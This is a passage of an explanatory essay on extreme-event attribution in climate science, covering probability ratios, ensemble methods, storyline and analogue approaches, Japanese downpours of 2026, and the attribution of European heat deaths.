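Research teams commonly make the comparison in one of two ways. A team can simulate the same period many times with and without human influence, as Pall and colleagues did for the floods of autumn 2000, and count how often the event occurs in each set. Alternatively, it can use simulations that run from the nineteenth century to the present with the forcings changing as they did historically, then fit the same curve that it fitted to the weather records. Modelling centres have already produced many simulations of the second type, so this method suits a team with only a few days.

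Pielke quotes the researchers as saying that the second method is based on the assumption that human emissions are the main cause of the trends in the models, and that it neglects natural forcings. Researchers can test this assumption by running the same model with only the natural forcings. If extremes become more common by about the same amount in those runs, emissions don't explain the trend. No comparable test exists for home runs or patents.

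Simulations also help separate the effect of greenhouse gases from El Niño and other natural cycles. Weather is chaotic, so two runs that start with tiny differences have unrelated weather after about two weeks. Researchers can therefore simulate the same decades many times to get many possible weather histories for one climate. They call such a set of runs an ensemble. If the model simulates the ocean, El Niño comes at different times in different runs, so its effects tend to cancel out in the average, while the effect of greenhouse gases is common to all the runs. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), a news release about a major review of the field, lists larger ensembles among the main reasons for the past decade's progress.

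In an invented example, a team simulates 30 years 50 times with human emissions and 50 times without them, which makes 1,500 years of each climate. Rainfall reaches a certain level in 45 of the years with emissions and 15 of the years without. The probability ratio is 3, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 5.4 due to chance alone. With only 100 years of each climate, the same probabilities would produce about three such years with emissions and one without, and the interval would run from 0.3 to 29. Real-world records are nearly always closer in length to the second case.

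Before using a model, the team compares its extremes with measurements. Otto and colleagues drop any model in which the statistics of the extremes, or selected features of the weather, differ too much from reality. For example, a model that put a region's heaviest rain in the wrong season would probably be producing that rain by the wrong process. The comparison can also affect how much confidence the team reports. In a study of drought in Syria, Iraq and Iran, the models simulated temperatures well over the flat basin of the Tigris and Euphrates and less well over the mountains of Iran, so WWA reported high confidence for the basin and medium confidence for Iran.

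A model can pass this test by producing hot days of about the right intensity and variability, even if it warms them too slowly, as nearly all models do at De Bilt. The test also depends on good measurements. For a drought study in western Ethiopia, WWA had only reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that combine a weather model with whatever observations exist. These disagreed widely, so passing a test against them is very weak evidence that a model is accurate.

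### How far this answers the objection

The baseball claim would fail WWA's requirement for suitable models, because no climate model simulates home runs. The more interesting question is how WWA handles a weather trend that its models can't explain.

Reliable measurements from the region of north-western Europe that Cyclone Friederike crossed in January 2018 show that strong winds over land have become much less common, but the models do not show this decline. The likely explanation is that the land surface has become rougher, which slows the wind, and the models leave this out. Because of this mismatch, WWA did not combine the two results or conclude that climate change had made such storms rarer. It treats heatwaves in India similarly, because the models lack the effects of irrigation. So Pielke's claim that the method can attribute any trend to climate change is true only of the fit to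 weather records, not of the full method.

Pielke replies that the models are subject to the same assumptions. Nearly all models do contain similar physics and simplifications, and Otto and colleagues acknowledge that the true error can be larger than the differences between models suggest. But if the conclusion is built into the simulations, the same problem affects work that Pielke accepts. He endorses the IPCC's practice of detecting a change in weather statistics and then identifying its causes, and scientists identify those causes largely by comparing simulations with and without human emissions.

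The objection has more force when the models give unclear results, because the researchers then have to use their judgement.

### Combining records with models

To combine the evidence, WWA first takes the logarithm of each probability ratio, so that a doubling and a halving are steps of equal size in opposite directions. It uses a similar calculation for changes in intensity.

The researchers first average the estimates from different sets of weather measurements. These sets all describe the same weather, so averaging them doesn't remove the effects of chance. The researchers therefore keep the full uncertainty from natural variability and add more for the disagreement between the sets.

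Each climate model has its own weather, so averaging several models does reduce the effects of chance. Otto and colleagues give model j the weight

w_j = 1/(σ_j² + s²)

where σ_j² is the variance of that model's estimate and s² is an extra variance that is the same for every model. They start with s² at zero. If the n models differ by more than natural variability can explain, they increase s² until

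Σ (μ_j − μ)²/(σ_j² + s²) = n − 1

where μ_j is the estimate from model j and μ is the weighted average. The left-hand side adds up how far the models are from their average, relative to their uncertainty, and n − 1 is about what it should be if chance were the only reason for the spread.

Finally, the researchers check whether the records and the models are compatible. If the gap between them is much larger than their combined uncertainty, they don't produce a joint figure. Otherwise they calculate two averages. The weighted one gives more influence to the more precise estimate, and the unweighted one treats records and models equally. In this invented example, the records are vague and the models are precise:

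| Evidence | Probability ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weather records | 4 | 1 to 16 |
| Climate models | 2 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Weighted average | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Unweighted average | 2.8 | 1.03 to 7.8 |

The models supply 94% of the weighted average, so Pielke's claim that WWA "bolts on" a comparison with models is misleading. With that much weight on the models, an error common to all of them would pass almost entirely into the result. A single model with very many runs can also distort the result by making the interval much too narrow.

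Otto and colleagues choose between the weighted and unweighted averages based on how much they trust the models for that kind of event. For three-day rain over the Seine basin in May and June, the models simulate the weather systems well and agree with the records, so WWA used the weighted average and reported that such rain had become at least 40% more likely, and probably more than twice as likely. For evaporation in western Ethiopia, the researchers thought the models were even less reliable than the disagreement between them implied, so they preferred the wider, unweighted interval.

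The researchers give another reason for favouring the weighted average. Records of rare events are short and give imprecise estimates, so an unweighted average is often statistically insignificant, and they worry that this would create "dangerously false feelings of security". This is a judgement about consequences, and someone more worried about false alarms could reasonably prefer the unweighted average, with its wider interval. The researchers calculate both, so readers can disagree with their choice.

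Records and models can also both show that an event became more likely but give very different estimates of how much. This is common in heatwave studies, including one of a 2023 heatwave in Madagascar, because models tend to underestimate how fast extreme heat has increased. In such cases, WWA reports only the lower bound. For Madagascar, some of the ratios were infinite, and the researchers had to replace them with finite numbers before averaging. One replacement rule gave a combined ratio of 4,920 and another gave 3,660. Otto and colleagues have high confidence in a strong trend but low confidence in the exact number.

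### The Pakistan floods of 2022

After the calculation, Otto and colleagues consider how well the curve fits, the quality of the data, the models' known faults, their projections for the future, the physics, and other published research. WWA's study of the 2022 floods in Pakistan relied on these considerations because its statistical results were so uncertain.

The team defined the event in two ways, as five days of extreme rain and as 60 days of monsoon rain. For the five-day rain, some models gave a best estimate of up to a 50% increase in intensity. To judge whether this reflected a real effect, the researchers looked at simulations of the future, as WWA does in every study. If the future trend differs in kind from the past one, they take it as a sign that human emissions aren't the only cause of the past trend. If the models show a clear trend in the future but not yet in the past, they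 report that a trend is emerging. For Pakistan, the future simulations supported an increase.

Physics also supported an increase in rainfall. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which links temperature to the amount of water vapour air can hold, implies about 7% more moisture for each degree of warming. WWA concluded that intense rainfall had become heavier as the world warmed. But with a little over 1°C of global warming, the relation alone explains an increase of less than 10%. The relation is therefore strong evidence that the rain became heavier, but weak evidence for the 50% increase found in some of the models.

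Neither the physics nor the future simulations established whether climate change had increased the 60-day rain, and the statistics were too uncertain to give a figure. The team still adopted the headline that climate change had increased extreme monsoon rainfall, relying on IPCC reports and individual studies. Pielke's word "assumption" comes closest to being accurate here. The researchers had good reasons to expect heavier monsoon rain in general, but they applied that finding to a flood whose own data couldn't confirm it, and the headline would have been better if it had said so.

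Otto and colleagues would like to replace this last stage with a Bayesian method, in which researchers state their prior expectations as probabilities and then update them with the data. Readers could then see how much of a conclusion came from expectations the researchers held before the flood. Otto and colleagues add, however, that such methods are harder for outsiders to follow.

### Which kinds of weather scientists can attribute

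In July 2026 a committee of 14 experts published a review of the field for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The committee was most confident in attribution for extreme heat and cold. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, it was less confident for heavy rain and drought, and had low confidence for specific tropical cyclones and wildfires. Its confidence was lowest for thunderstorms and tornadoes.

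The reason for this order is mostly physical. Greenhouse gases warm the air directly, so hot extremes become hotter and cold ones milder almost regardless of what else happens. Warmer air also holds more moisture, which makes heavy rain heavier. But storms also depend on atmospheric circulation, the pattern of winds that determines where weather systems form and how long they stay. According to a 2016 National Academies report, temperature has less direct control over circulation, which models simulate less reliably and scientists understand less well. Drought depends on both warming, which dries the soil, and circulation, which largely determines whether rain arrives.

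Climate models also simulate large events better than small ones. The cells of a global model are typically about 100 kilometres across. A heatwave covers hundreds of cells, but a thunderstorm is much smaller than one, so the model can't simulate it directly. Small storms are more likely to miss the weather stations, so researchers have poor records of them as well as poor models. Long records are especially scarce in poorer countries, so confidence is lower there for many types of weather.

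Descriptions of the review appear to disagree about tropical cyclones and wildfires. Science 2.0's *How Do Scientists Know Climate Change Made A Heat Wave Worse?* (2026), an article by four members of the committee, describes confidence for tropical cyclones as "relatively high". VX News' *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather* describes a chart that places cyclones, wildfires and droughts in the middle. Much of the difference probably depends on which part of the event people have in mind. A warmer sea supplies a hurricane with more moisture, so scientists can say a good deal about its rain. Several studies of Hurricane Harvey used different methods and broadly agreed that climate change had increased the rainfall. Whether the hurricane would have formed or taken the same path without climate change depends on winds.

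In Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves*, the committee's chair, James Hurrell, lists dangerous fire weather among the things that scientists can attribute to climate change with high confidence. The behaviour of an individual fire remains hard to attribute because it also depends on vegetation and other local conditions.

VX News describes a chart that plots the committee's confidence in attributing specific events to climate change against its understanding of how climate change affects that type of event. Confidence is lower than understanding for every type of weather. So even for heat, scientists know more about how warming affects heatwaves in general than about how it affected a particular one.

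The committee did not think that all the models' errors exaggerate the role of climate change, and the climate scientist Michael Mann thinks the errors mostly understate it. In *Comments on National Academy of Sciences Report on Climate Change*, Mann (2026) argues that current models poorly simulate a process in which waves in the jet stream, the band of fast wind high in the atmosphere, grow and get stuck, so that the weather beneath them lasts for days or weeks. Mann and his co-authors estimate that such episodes have increased from about one to about three each summer over the past half century, and he links them to the heatwaves in Europe in 2003 and the Pacific Northwest in 2021. If he is right, most studies of those heatwaves understate the effect of warming. The committee judged that nobody had yet definitively linked the increase to human-caused warming. Mann is defending his own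 research, but the models' slow warming of De Bilt's hottest days also suggests that they can understate the effect of climate change.

The committee's recommendations included global models with smaller grid cells, more studies that use several methods on the same event, and periodic peer review of the programmes that publish rapid studies. Such reviews would partly address Pielke's complaint about unreviewed reports, although a panel that accepts the basic method won't satisfy somebody who rejects it.

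### Machine learning in place of a climate model

Wildfires are hard to simulate with climate models, so some researchers use machine learning instead. They train a program on past fires to predict how likely a fire is to grow quickly in given conditions, then give it the same days with cooler temperatures and see how much the predicted risk falls. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) tests whether the results are trustworthy.

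A study of California wildfires used data on 17,910 days of fire between 2003 and 2020. It defined extreme growth as a fire growing by more than 10,000 acres in a day, which happened on 380 of those days. The study trained five types of model on weather and land conditions, then lowered the temperature to its pre-industrial level and adjusted the dryness of the air and vegetation to match, while keeping wind, rain and terrain the same.

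The five models predicted extreme days almost equally well. The probability that a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen extreme day than to a randomly chosen ordinary one was between 0.86 and 0.89. Yet on about 42% of the extreme days, the models disagreed about whether warming had raised or lowered the risk. On a typical extreme day, the highest estimate of the probability ratio was 1.47 times the lowest. The models agreed much more closely about all the extreme days together. All five found that warming had raised the risk, with ratios from 1.22 to 1.40.

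This can happen because each day occurs only once. The data show how often fires grew quickly on similar days, but not the true probability for a particular day. Models can therefore fit the data equally well and still divide the risk between days differently. Chou and colleagues warn that in a lawsuit over one fire, each side could choose the model that suited it. Averaging several models wouldn't prevent this, because each side could also choose which models to average.

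The model that predicts extreme days best may not give the most accurate estimate of the effect of warming. In simulations where the true effect was known, Chou and colleagues found that the usual prediction scores were only weakly to moderately related to how accurately a model estimated it. A model that overstated every risk by the same factor would still rank the days correctly and get the same score, but it would predict too many extreme days in the cooler climate. A measure of how closely the predicted risks match the actual frequency of extreme days was much more strongly related to the error in the estimated effect, with a correlation of 0.87.

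That correlation fell to 0.23 in a comparison between the present and a very hot climate at the end of this century. The models' training data included few days that hot, and their predictions were already worse on the hottest days in the data. Applying the models to a cooler past climate is safer, because present-day records include many cool days.

Chou and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several models, checking how different the two climates are, and giving estimates for many events together. Grouping events makes the estimate much more reliable, but the estimate then applies to California's extreme fire days as a group, and the effect of warming on any one day remains uncertain.

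## Evidence from the same weather in a cooler world

A flood needs wet air and winds that keep bringing it to the same place. Climate models are less reliable about the winds than about the moisture, so some researchers take the weather pattern behind a disaster as given, without estimating how often such winds occur. They place the pattern in a cooler atmosphere and work out how much less severe the result would have been. These methods are called conditional because their results apply only when that pattern occurs.

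### Storylines

In *Attribution of climate extreme events* (2015), the climate scientists Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd argued that researchers should stop asking whether warming made a storm's winds more common, because the answer would usually be too uncertain to be useful. They proposed asking how the known changes in heat and moisture affected the storm, given the winds that produced it. Shepherd (2016) called this the storyline approach, in contrast to the risk-based approach of groups such as WWA. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes have compared a storyline to an autopsy, in which a pathologist examines one body to find out how that person died. Allen wanted to study floods the way epidemiologists study lung cancer, by comparing rates.

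For a storm, researchers usually use a detailed weather model to simulate two versions of it, which Wehner calls the "event that was" and the "event that might have been". They start the first from the measured state of the air and sea a few days before the storm. For the second, they subtract the estimated human contribution from the temperature and humidity but leave the large-scale winds unchanged. They run each version several times with tiny differences at the start, then compare the rain. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of much attribution work, describes a study of this kind on Hurricane Ian in 2022. The study's researchers found that the storm dropped 18% more rain than it would have in a pre-industrial climate.

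For heatwaves, researchers can instead force a climate model to follow the observed large-scale winds throughout the event, then repeat the run with cooler starting conditions.

A storyline holds the large-scale weather pattern fixed, but a storm can still change within it. Wehner combines three studies of Hurricane Harvey into a best estimate that climate change increased its rainfall by 19%, about 2.5 times what the extra moisture alone would produce. This is probably because warmer conditions strengthen the storm's own winds, so it turns more of the available moisture into rain. In simulations of Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico in 2017, warming added the most rain where the storm was already wettest and reduced rain in the outer bands.

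Researchers can do a storyline study without a century of measurements or a climate model that produces the right number of storms. According to Otto, teams tend to choose the method when they don't expect the models to be good enough for a statistical study. But the runs cover only a few days, so they can't directly show whether such storms have become more common. The result also depends on how much warmth and moisture the researchers subtract, which they estimate from other models or long-term trends.

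### Rerunning a successful forecast

Forecasters test their weather models against the actual weather every day, which nobody can do with a simulation of the climate of 1900. In *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts*, Leach, Roberts and colleagues (2024), including Allen, used this advantage to study the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

The researchers began with a forecast that had predicted the heatwave days in advance, which is good evidence that the model can simulate the physics of that event. They then lowered the model's carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, removed the estimated human-caused warming from the ocean, and ran the forecast again many times. Each run gave a slightly different heatwave, so they could count how many exceeded the observed temperature with and without human influence. They concluded that human influence had made the heatwave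 at least 8 times as likely, with a range of 2 to 50.

WWA's figure for the same heatwave was at least 150. Both figures can be reasonable because WWA asked how often such heat would occur in any year, while Leach and colleagues asked how likely it was given the state of the atmosphere a few days earlier, when the conditions for a heatwave were already developing.

The starting date determines how much of the weather is held fixed. If the forecast starts two days before the peak, the winds will almost certainly develop as they did in reality, but the air and soil start with their present-day warmth and have little time to cool, so the rerun will understate the effect of warming. If it starts three weeks before, the air has time to adjust, but the forecast probably won't predict the heatwave. Leach and colleagues had to choose a date in between, and they wrote "at least" because the adjustment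 was incomplete.

Researchers can also do this before a disaster, using a forecast. That is riskier, because if the forecast is wrong, it can't support an estimate of how warming affected the actual storm. The Cato Institute cites a real-time analysis of Hurricane Florence from 2018, whose estimates fell by a factor of about ten in the peer-reviewed version.

### Searching old weather maps

Researchers can also study past days with similar weather maps, called analogues. They take the pattern of air pressure over a region on the day of the disaster, search an archive for the closest matches, and divide the matches into those from a cooler climate and those from a warmer one. Then they compare how hot or wet the two groups of days were. Because the pressure pattern is roughly the same in both groups, the comparison shows how the heat or rain that comes with it has changed.

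ClimaMeter, a research project based in France, compares similar weather patterns observed in earlier and more recent decades. *2026/09/21 Typhoon Dujuan* (Faranda, Tang and Zanchi, 2026) found that weather like the typhoon's now brings about 5–15% more rain to the Tokyo region than it did in 1950–1987. This method doesn't depend on how well a climate model simulates typhoons, but close matches are rare, and natural ocean cycles could also make one set of decades wetter than another.

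Simulated weather supplies many more matches. A team can search thousands of years of model output with warming and thousands without it, so emissions are the main systematic difference between the two sets. However, the team has to rely on the model to simulate rain accurately.

### Six downpours in Japan

Japan's Weather Attribution Center (WAC) searches simulated weather in this way. Researchers founded it on their own initiative in May 2025, according to Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2026). On 25 September 2026 it published an analysis of six downpours between mid-August and early September for which the authorities had issued level 5 warnings, the highest level. Tomonori Sato of Hokkaido University led the analysis.

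The downpour in Chiba, east of Tokyo, did the most harm. Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, reports that 115 mm of rain fell on the city of Chiba in one hour and 367 mm in 24 hours. Drains overflowed, 13 people died and several thousand homes were damaged. The Japan Meteorological Agency's review of the summer (2026) traces the rain to an unusual combination of a pool of cold air high in the atmosphere that had moved south to Japan, a large circulation of monsoon winds over the sea to the south, and a strong area of high pressure to the east.

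Sato's team used machine learning to find similar pressure patterns in d4PDF, a Japanese database of climate simulations with and without global warming. For each match, they took the highest 48-hour rainfall anywhere in the region, in this case Kanto, and counted how often it exceeded 200 mm. It did so in 21% of matches with warming and 9% without, a probability ratio of 2.3.

| Date (2026) | Place | Effect of warming on the chance of more than 200 mm in 48 hours |
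| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 August | Chiba | 2.3 times as likely |
| 27 August | Ishikawa and Toyama | possible effect, more similar cases needed |
| 30 August | Fukui | 8 times as likely |
| 5 September | Yakushima | 1.5 times as likely |
| 7 September | northern Izu Islands | less likely with warming |
| 8 September | Aichi and Gifu | possible effect, more similar cases needed |

WAC considers only the results for Chiba, Fukui and Yakushima strong enough to say that warming raised the risk. For the Izu Islands, it wants to account for local weather conditions and run more detailed simulations before drawing a conclusion. The islands are small, so a model that is good enough for Kanto may not be good enough for them, but the negative result could still be correct.

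The six cases are more informative together than separately because WAC covered every downpour in the period that reached the highest warning level and published the inconvenient result with the others. This avoids some of the selection problems that affect the field. But 200 mm in 48 hours is far less than Chiba received, so the ratio of 2.3 applies to a broader class of heavy rain under that weather pattern. The ratio of 8 for Fukui is hard to judge without the two percentages behind it.

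The Japanese government also studied six downpours of August and September 2026, only some of which were among WAC's six. Jiji Press' *Heavy Rain in Japan Intensified by Global Warming* reports that the rain was about 20% heavier than it would have been without warming since 1850. According to a longer Japanese report by the agency, the air was 1.3 to 1.6°C warmer and held 9.5% to 11.4% more water vapour, close to the usual 7% per degree. Rainfall rose by 15.7% to 22.9%, about twice as much as the vapour, because the extra moisture also strengthened the rising air in the storm clouds.

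The government's researchers simulated the events directly and found an increase in all six, including the rain in Ishikawa and Toyama, for which WAC drew no firm conclusion. This difference is expected, because a simulation that recreates one storm and then removes the warming has little random variation to hide the effect. WAC's matches resemble each other only in their pressure patterns, so their rainfall varies a lot and the team needs many of them to detect a change.

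The two methods can also give different estimates of warming's effect on the same event. The government simulation found that warming added 22.8% to the rain from Typhoon Dujuan (No. 25 in Japan), while ClimaMeter's estimate was 5–15%. Part of the gap probably comes from the baselines, since the world had already warmed somewhat by 1950–1987. The areas also differ, with ClimaMeter covering the Tokyo region and the government's case including the northern Izu Islands. The difference isn't a reason to reject either figure, but a newspaper that printed only one would overstate how precisely scientists know the answer.

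### The Russian heatwave of 2010

Studies can also disagree because some researchers measure an event's size and others measure its probability. The best-known case is the 2010 heatwave in western Russia, when Moscow had its hottest July on record.

Dole and colleagues (2011), in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?*, concluded that the heatwave was mainly natural. They attributed most of the extra heat to an area of high pressure that had stayed in place for weeks, as such areas sometimes do. Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of extreme events in a warming world*, estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without recent warming. They believed this contradicted the earlier result.

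An invented example shows how an extreme event can be mostly natural in size even though its occurrence is mostly due to warming. Suppose that the average July in a city used to be 18°C, that Julys vary around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, and that warming has raised the average to 19°C. One July reaches 23°C, which is 5°C above the old average. Warming contributed 1°C of that difference, and natural variation contributed the other 4°C. But warming has also raised the chance of a July at least that hot from about 1 in 160 to about 1 in 44. The probability ratio is 3.7, which means that almost three quarters of such Julys would not have been as hot without warming.

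Otto and colleagues (2012) found the same thing in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*. They simulated the 1960s and the 2000s many times. Heat like that of 2010 was about a 1-in-99-year event in the 1960s and a 1-in-33-year event in the 2000s. Both earlier papers could therefore be right, because such heat had become three times as likely, but most of the departure from a normal summer still came from the weather pattern.

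The same gap between size and odds underlies a current argument in Japan. WAC examined the record heat of 11–25 July 2026 using the average temperature about 1,500 metres above western and part of eastern Japan. It estimated that the chance of reaching the observed 20.3°C was 2.7% in the climate of 2026, or once in 37 years, and 0.006% without warming, or less than once in 10,000 years. Warming therefore made the heat about 450 times as likely, and WAC concluded that it could not have happened otherwise. Taishi Sugiyama of the Canon Institute for Global Studies objects, in a presentation whose title calls this claim a "climate fraud" (2026), that the whole temperature distribution moved by only 1.6°C. He compares the shift to the effect of a basketball shoe that makes people one centimetre taller on average.

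Sugiyama's arithmetic is sound, and a reader who hears only "could not have happened" may well think that warming supplied most of the heat. But reporting that a small shift makes a rare event much more common isn't fraud. A small shift matters a great deal if harm begins at a threshold, such as the temperature at which hospitals fill up, and much less if harm rises smoothly with each degree. Researchers should report both the change in temperature and the change in likelihood, as WAC's analysis does.

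### False alarms and missed effects

Storylines also became popular because their advocates think risk-based studies miss too many real effects. Scientists usually assume there is no effect (the null hypothesis) unless the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm (a type I error). The convention doesn't limit how often they miss a real effect (a type II error), which can happen most of the time when records are short and noisy.

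Suppose researchers study heavy rain in 100 places. Warming has made it more common in 80 of them, but the records are good enough to detect only 30% of the real changes. The researchers will correctly report an effect in 24 places, miss it in 56, and raise about one false alarm in the 20 places with no change. Nearly all their errors will be misses, so readers of their reports will think warming affects a quarter of these places when it affects four fifths.

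In 2011 Trenberth proposed reversing the burden of proof, because scientists already know that people have warmed the climate. Researchers would assume human influence on an event unless they could show that there was none. Lloyd and Oreskes (2018) defended this reasoning. They argued that statistics can't settle how to balance false alarms against misses, because that is a question of values, and that scientists who follow the usual convention will nearly always tell the public that an event is unrelated to climate change or that they don't know. Otto discusses a version of the argument, made by philosophers, that is about fairness. Poor countries tend to have poor weather records, so a purely statistical study is more likely to miss an effect there, and the countries with the best data will look the most damaged.

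The Cato Institute article accepts that the choice is one of values, but suggests that advocacy may be driving the change. It raises the question of whether the public is misled more by a study that admits a lack of evidence in one case or by one that wrongly blames climate change. That is a good question for events whose physics is uncertain. For example, the probability ratio for the 2015 Ethiopian drought could be anywhere from 0.3 to 5. The data are too weak for researchers to reject either "no effect", the usual default, or "an effect", Trenberth's default, and the interval is more informative than either. For heatwaves, where physics and records agree almost everywhere, assuming some human influence is much easier to justify.

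Otto accepts that purely statistical studies are too conservative, but denies that this is a reason to abandon probabilities. Her example is the 2022 drought in western Europe, for which a standard statistical combination of the evidence would have given a "not significant" result. The researchers also considered the physics, observed changes and future projections, and concluded that climate change had made the drought in the deeper soil three to four times as likely, and the drought at the surface five to six times. Using this wider evidence makes researchers less likely to miss a real effect, but the figure then depends on their judgement, so the critics' worry about false alarms applies to it too.

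### If the weather pattern itself changes

A storyline is less likely to miss the effect of heat and moisture, but it can't detect a change in the weather pattern, because the researchers have fixed the pattern in advance. Otto quotes a description of storylines as "incomplete assessments" for this reason. The missing part can be large, and simple arithmetic shows where it belongs. The chance that a given pattern brings extreme rain in a year is the chance that the pattern occurs, multiplied by the chance of extreme rain when it does. The full probability ratio for rain from that pattern is therefore

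(change in how often the pattern occurs) × (change in the chance of extreme rain, given the pattern)

WAC's ratio of 2.3 for Chiba is only the second factor. If warming left the pattern as common as before, the full ratio is also 2.3. If warming doubled the pattern's frequency, the full ratio would be 4.7, and if warming made it less than about 43% as common, such rain from that pattern would have become less likely. The first factor isn't needed to explain why the rain of 13 August was so heavy, but a city needs it to decide how large to build its drains.

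Studies of the September 2013 floods in Colorado disagreed over whether to take the weather pattern as given. Trenberth and colleagues emphasized the unusually warm sea off Mexico, which had supplied the storm with moisture. Hoerling and colleagues simulated how often five days of September rain that heavy would occur in the region under any weather pattern, and concluded that climate change had probably made such rain less likely. The two findings are compatible, because climate change could add moisture to each storm and still make storms of that kind less frequent.

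Changes in weather patterns can also add to the effect of warming. A search for analogues of Apollo, a Mediterranean storm of 2021, found that the patterns that lead to heavy storms had become significantly more frequent in September. MEXT studied the Japanese heat between 11 July and 5 August 2026, when the jet stream was further north than normal even though El Niño usually pushes it south over Asia and keeps Japanese summers cooler. Simulations with and without warming showed that warming had increased the chance of this northern position. A storyline study would have held the jet stream there in both worlds and missed that part of the human contribution.

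Some teams now estimate both factors. Otto cites a study that found climate change had made the rain that flooded Kyushu, in southern Japan, in July 2020 about 15% heavier and had also made that type of rainfall system more likely. Sato's group has since applied its own method to the same rain, in *Event attribution of the July 2020 heavy rainfall in Kyushu* (Kikuchi, Tamura and Sato, 2026). Counting how often the matching weather maps occur in each archive, as well as how much rain they bring, would supply the factor that WAC's ratios leave out, but models are least reliable at simulating that frequency.

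## From weather to deaths, damages and court cases

A family whose house flooded in Kyushu in July 2020, when warming made the rain about 15% heavier, probably wants to know whether the house would have stayed dry without that warming. Impact attribution tries to answer such questions by extending an estimate of warming's effect on the weather to deaths, damage or cost. This requires knowing how harm depends on weather. For floods, that relationship is hard to estimate, because 15% more rain may change nothing or may be enough to push a river over its wall. Heat is easier because many cities have long daily records of both temperature and deaths.

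### Europe's summer of 2026

Heat killed an estimated 50,391 people in 854 European cities between June and August 2026, and human-caused warming caused an estimated 32,619 of those deaths. The estimates come from Clair Barnes, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, and colleagues there and at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The total is 71% higher than the previous record of 29,480, set in 2022, according to The Korea Times' *Europe's killer heat this summer claims 50,000 lives*. The total excludes a deadly heatwave in May and everyone outside those cities, which hold about 40% of Europe's population.

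In LSHTM's *Climate change driven summer heat caused 16500 additional deaths across Europe*, the biostatistician Garyfallos Konstantinoudis, a co-author, explains that most people who die from heat are already ill and die at home or in hospital, and that doctors rarely mention heat on the death certificate. The certificate may record only a heart attack, so the researchers estimate the number of deaths from a temperature-mortality curve, which relates a city's temperature to the risk of dying there. They base the curve on past records and allow for differences between cities and age groups. Each city has a temperature at which the fewest people die, and the risk rises as days get hotter or colder than that.

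In its simplest form, the number of heat deaths on a hot day is

N × (R(T) − 1)

where N is the number of deaths the city would expect at its best temperature, and R(T) is the risk of dying at temperature T divided by the risk at the best temperature. The researchers add this up over the summer. Then they repeat the calculation for a summer without human influence on the climate. The Indian Express' *For Europe, a summer of record heat and 50,000 estimated deaths* (2026) explains that they use temperature data and climate models for this step, and that European summers are now about 2.5°C hotter on average than they would otherwise have been. The difference between the two totals is the number of deaths due to warming.

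Suppose that 100 people die in a city on a day at its best temperature, 20°C. These figures are invented:

| | Temperature | Relative risk | Heat deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With warming | 30°C | 1.25 | 25 |
| Without warming | 27.5°C | 1.10 | 10 |

Warming accounts for 15 of the 25 deaths, or 60%, although it added only 2.5 of the 10 degrees above the temperature at which deaths are lowest. Each extra degree adds more deaths than the one before, so the last few degrees cause most of the deaths.

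For the same reason, the share of heat deaths due to climate change is highest where heat used to be mild. In Eos' *Climate Change May Have Killed 16,469 People in Europe This Summer* (2025), Konstantinoudis, discussing the team's study of the previous year, says almost all heat deaths in northern Europe are due to climate change, because heat there rarely reached harmful levels before. Southern Europe has more heat deaths, but some would have happened anyway.

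The share of heat deaths attributed to warming also depends on how hot the summer would have been naturally. The team attributed 68% of heat deaths to warming in 2025 and 65% in 2026. The share fell even though the number of deaths due to warming roughly doubled, because the number that would have occurred without warming rose even faster, from about 7,900 to about 17,800. The weather patterns of 2026 would have produced a hot summer even without warming.

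### How far to trust the death toll

Barnes, Konstantinoudis and Masselot (2026) estimate a total of 24,404 heat deaths for the summer of 2025, with a 95% interval of 21,968 to 26,806. That is about 10% either way, narrow compared with most intervals in event attribution. But the calculation assumes that people still respond to heat as they did in the years used to estimate the curve. If they have since bought air conditioners or learned to check on elderly neighbours, the estimate will be too high. It may be too low if people are already exhausted when a fifth heatwave arrives in one summer, or if the temperature goes beyond anything in the records.

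The researchers can partly check this. For the British heatwaves of May and June 2026, their method gave 2,700 excess deaths, and the UK's health statistics agency estimated 2,800. Konstantinoudis told reporters that most such comparisons matched fairly well. These matches are good evidence for the total, but they don't test the share of deaths due to climate change, because nobody has death records from a Europe without warming. That share depends on the shape of the curve and how much of the local warming the researchers attribute to people. The team thinks its 2025 estimate was conservative because climate models tend to underestimate European warming, as they do at De Bilt.

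The total also counts a death that heat brought forward by a few weeks the same as one it brought forward by decades. More than half of the people who died in 2026 were 85 or older, and more than 800 were between 20 and 44.

Warmer weather also prevents some deaths in winter. Earlier assessments put deaths from cold in Europe far above deaths from heat, so it isn't obvious that warming increases the yearly total. *Estimating future heat-related and cold-related mortality under climate change* projected both for the same 854 cities and found that, unless people adapt to heat, the additional heat deaths will outnumber the cold deaths avoided. That projection doesn't give the balance for 2026. The figure of 32,619 covers only summer deaths due to warming, and the net effect over the whole year could be quite different.

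A share of deaths in a population is hard to apply to one person. In the invented city, 125 people died on the hot day, and nobody can tell which 25 of them the heat killed. If a family knows only that a relative died that day, the chance that warming made the difference is 15 in 125, or 12%. If a doctor has found that heat was the cause, the chance is 15 in 25, or 60%. Only the second figure is above the 50% threshold that civil courts use.

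### Exposure and vulnerability

A hot day kills more people in a city of old, badly insulated flats than in one with air conditioning. Disaster researchers separate the hazard (here, the heat) from exposure (the people and buildings in its way) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them). Some worry that attribution draws attention to the hazard and away from the other two.

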